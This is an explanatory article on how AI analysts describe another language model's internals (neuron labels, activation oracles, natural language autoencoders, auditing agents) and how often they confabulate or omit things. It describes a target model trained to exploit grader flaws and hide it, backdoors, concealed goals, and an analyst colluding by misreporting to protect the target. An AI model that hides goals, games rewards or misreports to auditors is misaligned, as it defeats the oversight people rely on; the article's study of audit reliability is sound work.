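# Trusting an AI Analyst of Another Model's Internals

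## What does an AI analyst of a model's internals do?

An AI analyst of a model's internals is an AI system that describes in ordinary language what the numbers inside another AI system represent. The system under study is called the target model, and it is nearly always a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers build analysts to find things that a target model's answers can leave out, such as a false association from its training, a suspicion that the conversation is a test, or a goal it has learned to conceal. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has already used an analyst in its pre-deployment safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, as its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes.

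The analyst's descriptions are easy to read but much harder to verify, because the analyst is also a language model prone to fluent guessing, and in several leading designs it starts as a copy of the model it describes.

### Activations, layers and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers. The list as it stands after one layer, for one token, is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of each layer as a sum:

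new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token's list of numbers separately. Because each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, later layers can use information from earlier ones. An activation from a middle layer may therefore contain the topic of the text, its tone, a guess about the user and a plan for the next line, mixed together in the same numbers.

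Studying what makes single units, called neurons, respond does not unmix them well, because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which Barez and colleagues call polysemanticity. So researchers often look for features instead. A feature here is a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed set of proportions across all the numbers in the list, which tends to be present when the text contains one recognisable kind of thing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of active features, drawn from a very large dictionary. Training does not name the features, so somebody has to look at the texts that activate each one and work out what they have in common.

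Researchers gave the job of interpreting neurons and features to AI because there are too many for people to get through. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and a person who spent five minutes on each would need about 38,000 hours to label them all. SAE dictionaries are even larger. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) puts the number of features at tens of millions for one public set of SAEs covering two small Google models, and at hundreds of millions or even billions for the bigger Llama models. Each feature also has a separate value at every token of every text.

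### Labelling a feature and simulating it

The oldest method still in use comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023), which used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. GPT-4 read excerpts of text along with a neuron's activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A second run of GPT-4 then received only the explanation and some text, and predicted the activation at each token. If the predictions matched the real activations, the explanation got a high score.

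OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than humans'.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, made this cheaper and better. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the lab's procedure for describing the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of that model.

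1. Run a large body of chats and web text through the target and keep the excerpts on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show 10 to 20 of these to an explainer model, with the strongly activating tokens marked, and have it write a description. Repeat with different excerpts to get a pool of candidates.
3. Give each candidate to a simulator, a model that predicts from the description alone how active the neuron will be at each token of new text, on a scale from 0 to 10.
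4. Compute the correlation between predicted and real activations over 25 fresh excerpts, of which 20 are strong activators and five are random. Keep the candidate with the highest correlation.
5. Train a new explainer on the winning descriptions, so that good ones come more cheaply next time.

One neuron in layer 31 shows why the pool of candidate descriptions matters. Its top excerpts included a legal notice in capital letters, a Russian passage and an Italian sentence about black holes. The explainer produced "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01. A description about stability and reliability scored 0.08, and one about capital letters scored 0.28. The best score, 0.86, went to the word fragment "ab", as in "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". All four read like reasonable labels, and without the simulator a reader would have had little reason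 to prefer the right one.

The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. They cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) later extended the approach beyond labels by also training models to predict what happens when someone alters an activation and to name the input tokens that decide an answer. Transluce has also released a simulator from that project, which anyone can use to score a label.

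The score measures prediction, though, and a label can predict well while being wrong about the feature. EleutherAI, an open research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but a simulator using it can still achieve a high correlation. Choi and colleagues included random excerpts to penalise broad labels, but five random excerpts will seldom contain "stop" in another context. OpenAI had already conceded that even a high-scoring explanation may fail on unfamiliar text, because it only describes a correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations more strictly, checking whether each neuron responds to all the texts that fit its label and no others, and whether it has any causal role in how the model handles the concept. Even the explanations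 with the highest confidence did badly on both tests.

Choi and colleagues checked the analyst with a simulator they built by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model whose neurons they were labelling.

### Verbalizers: activation oracles

A label describes one component across many texts. Someone investigating a particular odd answer instead wants a description of everything that one activation holds at one moment. Models that turn activations into this kind of text are called verbalizers.

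One type is the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about activations inserted into its input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues developed it from an earlier method called LatentQA (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). The researcher runs the target model on some text and saves its activations at a chosen layer. The oracle then gets a separate prompt containing the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens (question marks, in practice), and a question such as whether the text is positive in tone, but not the text itself.

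The activations enter through the placeholders. The oracle processes its own prompt as far as its second layer, and there the researcher's code changes its activation at each placeholder according to this rule:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · (v / ‖v‖)

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the saved activation from the target, and the double bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by the length of h rescales it to match the oracle's own activation.

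For example, suppose v is (3, 4), which has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and h is (10, 0), which has length 10. The rule adds (6, 8) to h, and the oracle continues with (16, 8). If v were (30, 40), ten times as long, the result would be the same, so the oracle cannot detect anything the target encodes in the length of an activation.

The target's direction is added to h rather than written over it because overwriting made the vector lengths at these positions grow by about five orders of magnitude during training (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*).

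An untrained model can interpret little of such input, so Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples ask about the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. Others are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true. The largest group asks the oracle to guess up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the saved activations. This task needs no human labels and can use any text.

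Researchers hope this training carries over to quite different kinds of questions. In one test, the target has been trained to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without ever writing the word itself. The oracle receives the target's activations and is asked what the word is. It gets some of the words right, which is impressive because they appear nowhere in the text. But Karvonen and colleagues did not train the oracle to express uncertainty, and they warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

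As Torrielli and colleagues point out, the oracle and the target are also usually the same chat model, sharing all their weights (the numbers set by training) except for two small add-on sets called adapters.

### Verbalizers: natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle depends on people to supply training questions with known answers and to think of the right question when using it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that avoids both requirements. Its natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models that both start as copies of the target model.

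The verbalizer in the pair reads a fixed prompt in which an activation, scaled by a constant, replaces one token. It then writes four or five snippets of text describing that activation. The reconstructor receives only the snippets and predicts the activation from them. It is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the snippets inside its own fixed prompt, and a learned linear adjustment turns its activation at the last token into the prediction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the pair to an SAE, except that ordinary English replaces the dictionary of features and nobody has to label anything afterwards.

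The measure of success is the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the real activation h and the guess ĥ:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Since a raw distance means little to anyone, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The h̄ in the denominator is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output this average, regardless of the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If outputting the average gives an error of 1.0 and the NLA reduces the error to 0.3, the FVE is 0.7.

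Training improves the verbalizer and the reconstructor together. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations that lead to a smaller reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learns to make closer guesses from the same explanations.

The loss doesn't measure truth or even readability, so two models trained this way could in principle settle on a private code. In early experiments, some runs did degenerate into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The remedy is a warm start before the main training, in which Claude Opus 4.5 writes short summaries of many text fragments. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. The main training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty on KL divergence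 that discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from where it began.

The warm start keeps the output in English, but it also influences what the explanations say. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instructed Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each fragment, and they admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. An NLA explanation therefore starts as an imitation of one model's ideas about what happens inside another, and it is unclear how much the later training corrects this. A similar system by a researcher named Chalnev shows that reconstruction can succeed for reasons other than a good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's explanations were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took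 this mainly as a sign that the loop was working and did not conclude that the descriptions were good.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They took the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and passed it to the verbalizer. Snippets of the output described a playful verse with a punchline, probably about a rabbit that eats carrots, and included several possible endings containing "rabbit" or "habit". The reconstructor turned this text back into an activation. Training favours explanations that contain "rabbit" if the word brings the reconstructed activation closer to the original, and the method provides no other reason to expect the word to reflect something real. The researchers concluded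 that the model had already planned its rhyme at the line break, and a separate steering test supported this.

The same explanation also quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the prompt. Anthropic advises reading such texts for their themes and not relying on any single claim.

### Agents that investigate and report

An NLA writes up to 500 tokens of explanation for each activation it reads. For a 10,000-token transcript, it can write up to five million tokens at a single layer, and someone or something then has to analyze them. Researchers increasingly give this job to agents, which are language models that choose tools, run experiments and decide what to try next.

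Some agents study single components. An early one, MAIA, proposes inputs, examines the activations and plans further experiments, as Atkinson and Feucht describe in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024). *SAGE* (2025) applies the idea to SAE features. The agent drafts several competing explanations of a feature and, for each, writes a new text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right. It runs the text through the target model, measures the activation, and then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation. This could show that the label for "stop" is too broad. If the agent writes "stop the car" and the feature does not activate, the label has to change. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) adds a record that links each hypothesis to its tests and their numerical results, so that others can retrace how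 the agent arrived at a label.

Some systems that look like agents don't run their own experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares a research agent with a one-shot system, in which Claude Opus 4.1 receives a fixed batch of experimental results and interprets them in a single pass. Their final descriptions can look similar, but only the research agent could test its own ideas.

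The most ambitious agents audit an entire model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one and tested it on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that grades its answers, and to hide doing so. The test was an auditing game, in which an auditor must find a hidden property that researchers planted. The agent can talk to the target, apply an NLA or an SAE to its activations and, in some runs, search its training data. In a typical successful run, the agent gets the target to put chocolate in a recipe where it doesn't belong, applies the NLA across the response, finds explanations that connect the chocolate with "known reward model biases", and then submits a report.

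That report depended on several models. The NLA started from the target's own weights, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries for the warm start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the auditor, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the result. Two of the researchers also graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader until it agreed with them. A reader of the final report may find it hard to tell which step caused a mistaken conclusion, or whether the evidence from the internals contributed to the conclusion at all. Barez and colleagues note that agents can also investigate a model from its behaviour alone, and that tools such as activation oracles have not clearly helped them so far.

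### Error, blind spot and collusion

An analyst's report could fail to mention the target's hidden goal for three very different reasons.

An analyst's faulty explanation may be an honest error, made because it guessed badly or because its training never covered similar cases. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that explanations of activations can be inaccurate or incomplete, and an honest analyst can fail in either way. An analyst confabulates when it makes a fluent claim that the evidence does not support. When models confabulate in explaining themselves, Barez and colleagues attribute this to training, which teaches models to write knowledgeable text but not to report faithfully on their own workings.

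Or the analyst may have a blind spot and fail to report information that is in the activation. The worrying kind is one it shares with the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the case of a model with a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes it misbehave. The model may be unable to put the trigger into words even though other techniques can detect it, and a verbalizer that began as a copy of that model might have the same limitation. They call this concern speculative. If it is right, asking the analyst again will not help, since every attempt starts from the same weights.

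The remaining possibility is collusion, in which the analyst gives misleading explanations that protect the target. The two models don't need to communicate to do this. If the target has learned to conceal a goal, an analyst copied from the target may have the same habit and apply it when describing the target's activations. Barez and colleagues treat strategic misreporting separately from confabulation, as something sufficiently capable models might do in high-stakes settings.

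An ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish between kinds of error. Suppose an analyst scores 90% on a test of 200 activations with known answers. If the 20 mistakes are random, the analyst is a decent but noisy instrument, and repeating the measurement will help. If all 20 involve one kind of content that neither model can put into words, repetition won't help, but an analyst of a different design might do better. If all 20 are cases in which the correct answer would have incriminated the target model, the analyst is useless for an audit.

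The score also covers only questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured false claims in NLA explanations by checking statements about the text the target model had read, because anyone can compare those with the text. They had no such check for statements about what the model believed or intended.

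## How often does the analyst say false things, and why?

Most of the claims that an NLA's explanations make about the target model's input text are wrong. All published error rates for NLAs are for these checkable claims, not for claims about what the target believes or intends.

### What researchers counted as false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on text of the kind that language models train on. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the NLA's checkable claims and judged each one against the text. The text supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the subject. For example, for a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

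Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the NLAs that Anthropic has released for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their judge, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, passed a claim only if it could quote words in the source that supported the claim directly or by reasonable inference. A claim failed if the source contradicted it or didn't support it. Between 76% and 93% of claims failed, depending on the model, and the failed claims made up more than half of the explanations' text. The judge skipped predictions about what would come next and claims about hidden computation.

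These figures don't show that the NLA for Opus 4.6 is better than the open ones, because the judges, texts and rules all differed, and Lek and colleagues pooled every kind of claim into one number.

The same study found the explanations very useful. A judge that saw only the explanation, and not the source, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates between 96.6% and 99.0% of the time. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

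### How a mostly false explanation can be useful

One of the source texts reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The NLA's explanation wrongly gave the man's full name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. But a reader still learns that the passage is about somebody's real name and has just stated it. That is enough to pick the right continuation out of ten if the other nine come from passages about cookery or football. The error rate counts every claim equally, but the reader may need only one or two good ones.

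Lek and colleagues also tested whether the explanations convey more than the topic. They paired source texts that share many words but give different answers to a question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to who lent the book. Without an explanation, the judge was at chance, or 50%. With explanations from the NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the right answer rose to between 68% and 82% (converted from their log units). After the warm start alone, it was between 60% and 67%. So training after the warm start adds specific information, but the reader still gets a good deal less from the explanations than one might expect from the 96%.

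*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested a similar distinction on one released NLA, scoring each description by how closely the NLA's reconstructor could reproduce the real activation from it. Descriptions of the right activation scored higher than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when a description was compared with a copy that had one claim changed, the original scored higher only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points, 35 cases), so the reconstructor may have done no better than chance.

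A weakness of that second test is that it treats the NLA's own explanation as the true version. If most claims in such explanations are false, many of the comparisons were between two false claims, and the reconstructor had no right answer to prefer.

### Why the reward does not favour true claims

The verbalizer's reward is the negative reconstruction error, which doesn't depend on the source text or on what the explanation means. The main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* is that a sentence can therefore contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

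Suppose, as a toy example, that activations can only point right, left, up or down, written (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and that all four are equally common. The verbalizer writes "up" when the activation points right and "right" when it points up, but describes the other two directions correctly. Because the reconstructor trains on these explanations, it learns the swap and reconstructs every activation correctly, so the reward is perfect even though half of the explanations are false.

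Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, studied small artificial NLAs in which the true content of every activation was known. All five runs of standard training produced false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Most of that dependence disappeared with a separately trained reconstructor, which suggests that the analyst and its original reconstructor had learned a private convention.

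Dingeto tested the NLA released for Qwen2.5-7B by changing each of 1,517 specific claims to a false alternative and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Only about 2% of the changes made a detectable difference. For the rest, the verbalizer would apparently have received the same reward for either version. The 2% is a lower bound because the method isn't sensitive. In a control where a topic was known to be in the activation, the method found the topic only 28% of the time.

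Part of the reason is that the activation mostly lacked the details. A probe, a simple decoder trained to read one kind of information from activations, was about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general gist. When a verbalizer writes a person's name in these circumstances, the name is largely a guess.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, deleted claims one at a time and found that removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, though the pattern was noisy. They reasoned that training should therefore reduce false claims over time, but the rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, the share of false claims rose as reconstruction improved.

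### What the best possible reconstructor cannot reward

Lek and colleagues identify another gap in the reward, which would remain even with a perfect reconstructor. Researchers scale the activations and the guesses to length 1. For a given explanation z, let μ(z) be the average of all the activations that would lead the verbalizer to write z. The smallest average loss that any reconstructor can achieve is then

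2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

For an activation h and a guess u, both of length 1, the squared distance ‖h − u‖² equals 2 − 2(h·u), where h·u is the dot product. Averaging over the possible activations replaces h with μ(z), which gives 2 − 2(μ(z)·u). The best guess u points in the same direction as μ(z), so the dot product equals the length of μ(z).

So the best achievable loss depends only on the average of the possible activations. In the four-direction case, the average without any explanation is (0, 0), and the loss is 2. If the verbalizer truthfully writes "horizontal" for an activation that points right, this rules out up and down, but right and left also average to (0, 0), so the loss is still 2. The reconstructor could guess "right", but it would be correct half of the time (loss 0) and as wrong as possible the other half (loss 4), which also averages to 2.

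The explanation "right or up" also leaves two possibilities. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, and the loss falls to about 0.59. The two explanations are equally true and informative, but only this one increases the reward.

The example shows that the reward can miss true information, but not that it encourages false information. Lek and colleagues left open whether fixing this gap would also reduce confabulation.

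### Flow-NLA

Their fix, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a different job. As well as the explanation, it receives a noisy copy of the activation:

x_t = a_t·x + b_t·ε

Here x is the rescaled activation, ε is random noise, and a_t and b_t set the proportions of each, with a_t² + b_t² = 1. The reconstructor tries to separate the activation from the noise. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when its explanation makes this easier, and the reward is summed over noise levels from nearly pure noise to nearly clean.

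Suppose the true activation is "right", (1, 0), and the noisy copy is at (0.55, 0.5) after correcting for scale. That point is 0.67 away from "right" and 0.74 away from "up", so the copy alone hardly favours either. The explanation "horizontal" rules out "up", which moves the reconstructor's estimate towards "right". This explanation scored nothing before, but averaged over many such cases it now scores about log 2, or 0.69, the value of halving the possibilities.

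The table gives the results for three target models. "Retrained" means the standard method, as Lek and colleagues ran it themselves.

| Target model | NLA | Claims false or unsupported | True continuation chosen | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 92.6% | 98.0% | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Retrained | 83.7% | 97.6% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 96.6% | 0.99 |
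| Gemma-3-12B | Released | 83.1% | 96.6% | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Retrained | 77.8% | 96.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 96.2% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Retrained | 81.3% | 96.0% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 95.4% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA lowers the share of false or unsupported claims by 8 to 17 percentage points compared with the retrained NLAs, and is almost as useful on this test. On another test, predicting whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, it did slightly worse on two of the three models. Even in the best result, three in five claims were unsupported.

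Flow-NLA mostly prevents the share of false claims from rising during reinforcement learning. Standard training raised it by up to 11 points from its level after the warm start, while Flow-NLA kept it near or below that level. Most of the false claims, then, were already present before reinforcement learning began.

### The model that wrote the summaries

That makes the warm start an obvious possible cause. Claude writes the warm-start summaries with the full text in front of it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues invited it to include specific examples from the text. The verbalizer must imitate these summaries from a single activation, which may not contain the specifics, so it probably learns to include a quotation whether or not the activation contains one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also observed that one feature of Claude's style, its short paragraphs, persisted throughout training.

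An experiment from July 2026 tested how much the content of the summaries matters by changing only the summaries. Lek and colleagues cite it for its finding that similar reconstruction scores can go with very different levels of plausibility. The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, using 20,000 documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000.

In the most revealing version, they told Claude to write summaries in which every statement was false but related to the text. When summarizing an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

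The researchers ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 score each claim against the text, with partial credit. They called a claim that fitted the text "plausible" rather than "true" because nobody knows what the activation encodes.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
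| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries ended up reconstructing almost as well as the ordinary NLA, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. A user who looked only at the FVE could not tell which of the two had started from false summaries. The ordinary NLA's claims also became less plausible during training, which is consistent with the rise in false claims that Lek and colleagues saw but not with the flat rate that Anthropic reported for its own models.

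The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the last word matters a great deal for reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false claims follow a pattern. If texts about exercise classes tend to produce one kind of invention and texts about cookery another, the reconstructor can learn to infer the topic from the invention, just as it can learn that "up" means right.

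Two control experiments gave more reassuring results. In the first, the researchers ended every summary with an opinion that Qwen almost certainly doesn't hold, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence during the warm start, but it disappeared from all explanations within the first 100 of about 780 steps of reinforcement learning. In the second, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the wording of every summary so that it would be harder to remove. Carthage still appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. At the end, two of 1,000 explanations mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed affection for it.

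The likely reason is lack of space. An explanation in this set-up can be at most 150 tokens long, and praise for Carthage uses up tokens without helping the reconstructor. This suggests that training a normal NLA would probably remove those of Claude's biases that show up equally in every summary. A mistake that depends on the text could remain, because it helps to identify the activation. For instance, if Claude wrongly wrote "the model suspects a test" about every oddly formatted prompt, the reconstructor could use the phrase as a sign of odd formatting, and there would be little pressure in training to remove it.

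These results all come from one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters and a small training set. Even the ordinary NLA in the experiment produced far fewer plausible claims than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, so the effect may be weaker in large models. But the Opus 4.6 NLA has a lower FVE (0.61) than the experiment's ordinary NLA despite being much more accurate, which is another sign that FVE and accuracy have little to do with each other.

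### Rewarding accuracy directly

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce false claims by rewarding the verbalizer for accuracy. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B in the usual way, then continued for 50 more steps with this extra reward. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text and four continuations that the target might write, then scored each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9. The extra training made the explanations substantially more accurate about the text. Its one clear drawback was that the NLAs became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had artificially added to the target's activations.

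The timing of the accuracy reward mattered. When Bazzani and Mossing applied it throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by claiming less. For example, one text was about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as the prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA with the accuracy reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university, which was correct but of little use.

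Training for longer doesn't solve the problem either. Bazzani and Mossing tracked how well explanations revealed two things an auditor might want to know, the method the target used on a maths problem and the period in which a passage was written. Both scores improved sharply in the first 100 steps and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training can replace details useful to an auditor with details more useful to the reconstructor.

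### Activation oracles: vague answers and confident guesses

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, so their training penalises false answers, but they still give them. In the Taboo test, where the oracle has to name a secret word, Karvonen and colleagues report 21% accuracy. This was a clear advance on the best of the other interpretability tools, which scored 4%, but an investigator who didn't know the word would get a wrong answer about four times in five.

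The wrong answers look plausible. Torrielli and colleagues sorted oracles' wrong free-text answers and found that some repeated a word from the question, such as "secret", and others a word from the target's prompt, such as "password". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their own oracles about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it invented a theory about memorable brand names. They found such errors harder to spot than those of an NLA, because an oracle can build a plausible answer around the question. Rewording a question could also raise or lower an oracle's score by ten points.

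Jakkli and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of oracles on unfamiliar tasks, reported in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. They used the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3 models, and found that the answers were often too vague to be proved wrong. When pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made things up. In a longer online account of the work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a Claude Opus judge rated 49.4% of answers vague or generic across 77 queries about the target's reasoning on maths, physics and logic problems. For example, when asked what the target was uncertain about, the oracle often replied that the target was uncertain about its calculations, which is uninformative because it would be true of almost anyone doing a hard calculation. The 49.4% figure covers only ordinary reasoning problems,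 and there is no equivalent figure for the safety tasks.

Jakkli and colleagues also designed tasks that an oracle couldn't solve by recovering nearby words from the activations, which its training makes it good at. In one, the target received an arithmetic problem and the oracle had to predict the answer before the target wrote it. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, including "10" and "12" for every problem, whether the answer was 138 or −8369. The researchers didn't check whether the right number was among the oracle's less likely guesses.

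In another experiment, the target worked on a problem that was either complete or missing key facts, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. The researchers took 54 short phrases that fitted both versions, such as "No, because it's a", and gave the oracle the target's activations on each phrase in both versions. Because the words were identical, the oracle could only tell the versions apart from the activations. It gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing. When nothing was missing, it reported missing information 59% of the time.

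When the researchers pushed the target slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the target's writing. Oracles did better when they could choose from a list of possible answers. But some of their apparent successes may have come from their own knowledge of the subject and not from the activations.

Better training data helps somewhat. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes training on questions that can be answered from the activations but not from nearby words alone. It reports statistically significant but modest reductions in both vagueness and hallucination.

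### Claims about the target's thinking

An auditor mainly wants to know what the target believes or intends, but the error rates for NLAs don't carry over to claims about that, because *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested only claims that can be checked against a transcript. Claims about beliefs or intentions might be less reliable than claims about the text, since no one can catch the mistakes, or they might be more reliable.

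Some claims that count as errors may be the most valuable ones. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inferred that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This guess led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A judge who compared the explanation with the prompt would have had to mark "the user is Russian" as unsupported, even though it apparently described how the model represented the user.

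Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study of claims about the text is the basis for Anthropic's advice to read explanations for their themes, and for the practice of giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Both rules depend on claims about the model behaving the same way. Bazzani and Mossing's accuracy reward is similarly limited, because it neither rewards nor penalises claims about the model's inner state. An NLA trained with it will make fewer mistakes that a reader can catch, but nobody has measured how the training affects the mistakes a reader can't catch.

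## What can the analyst fail to report?

An analyst can also mislead by leaving something out. A reader can check a false claim against the text, or at least doubt it, but has nothing to check when the analyst omits something. If a target model has a hidden goal and the analyst never mentions it, the report looks just like a report on a harmless model.

How reassuring a clean report is depends on how often the analyst would have mentioned a goal that was really there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the analyst never reports a goal that doesn't exist. If the analyst catches 94% of real goals, a clean report lowers the chance to about 0.7%. If it catches only 35%, the chance falls to 6.7%, and the auditor has learned very little. (Both rates come from the experiment below, in which the analyst had to name a hidden word.)

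NLA training does not require explanations to be complete. As *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* points out, the reconstructor's guess is compared with only one activation, never with rival candidates, so an explanation doesn't have to rule anything out. If it doesn't mention that the model suspects a test, that doesn't mean the verbalizer checked for suspicion and found none. The warm start also teaches the verbalizer to be selective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Claude to pick the four or five features that matter most for predicting the next words, and a hidden goal may not affect those words.

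### An oracle that learned to miss a word

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether training an activation oracle on a particular model makes it better at reading that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations, and one more on those of the original Qwen3-8B.

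All the oracles started from the same original weights and trained on the same general-purpose questions. They differed only in which model supplied the activations. In the test, each oracle received activations from a word-hiding model's response, along with the question "What is the secret word in this text?"

Surprisingly, the oracle that had trained on the "moon" model was the worst at finding "moon" in that model. The table shows how often the oracles named the exact word, averaged over the five words. The target models had trained only on Taboo conversations and would give hints.

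| What the target was doing | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracle trained on a model hiding a different word | Oracle trained on a model hiding the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Responding to tricks meant to extract the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Thinking about the word without revealing it | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Giving a fixed neutral reply, such as "I understand" | 68% | 4% | under 1% |
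| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

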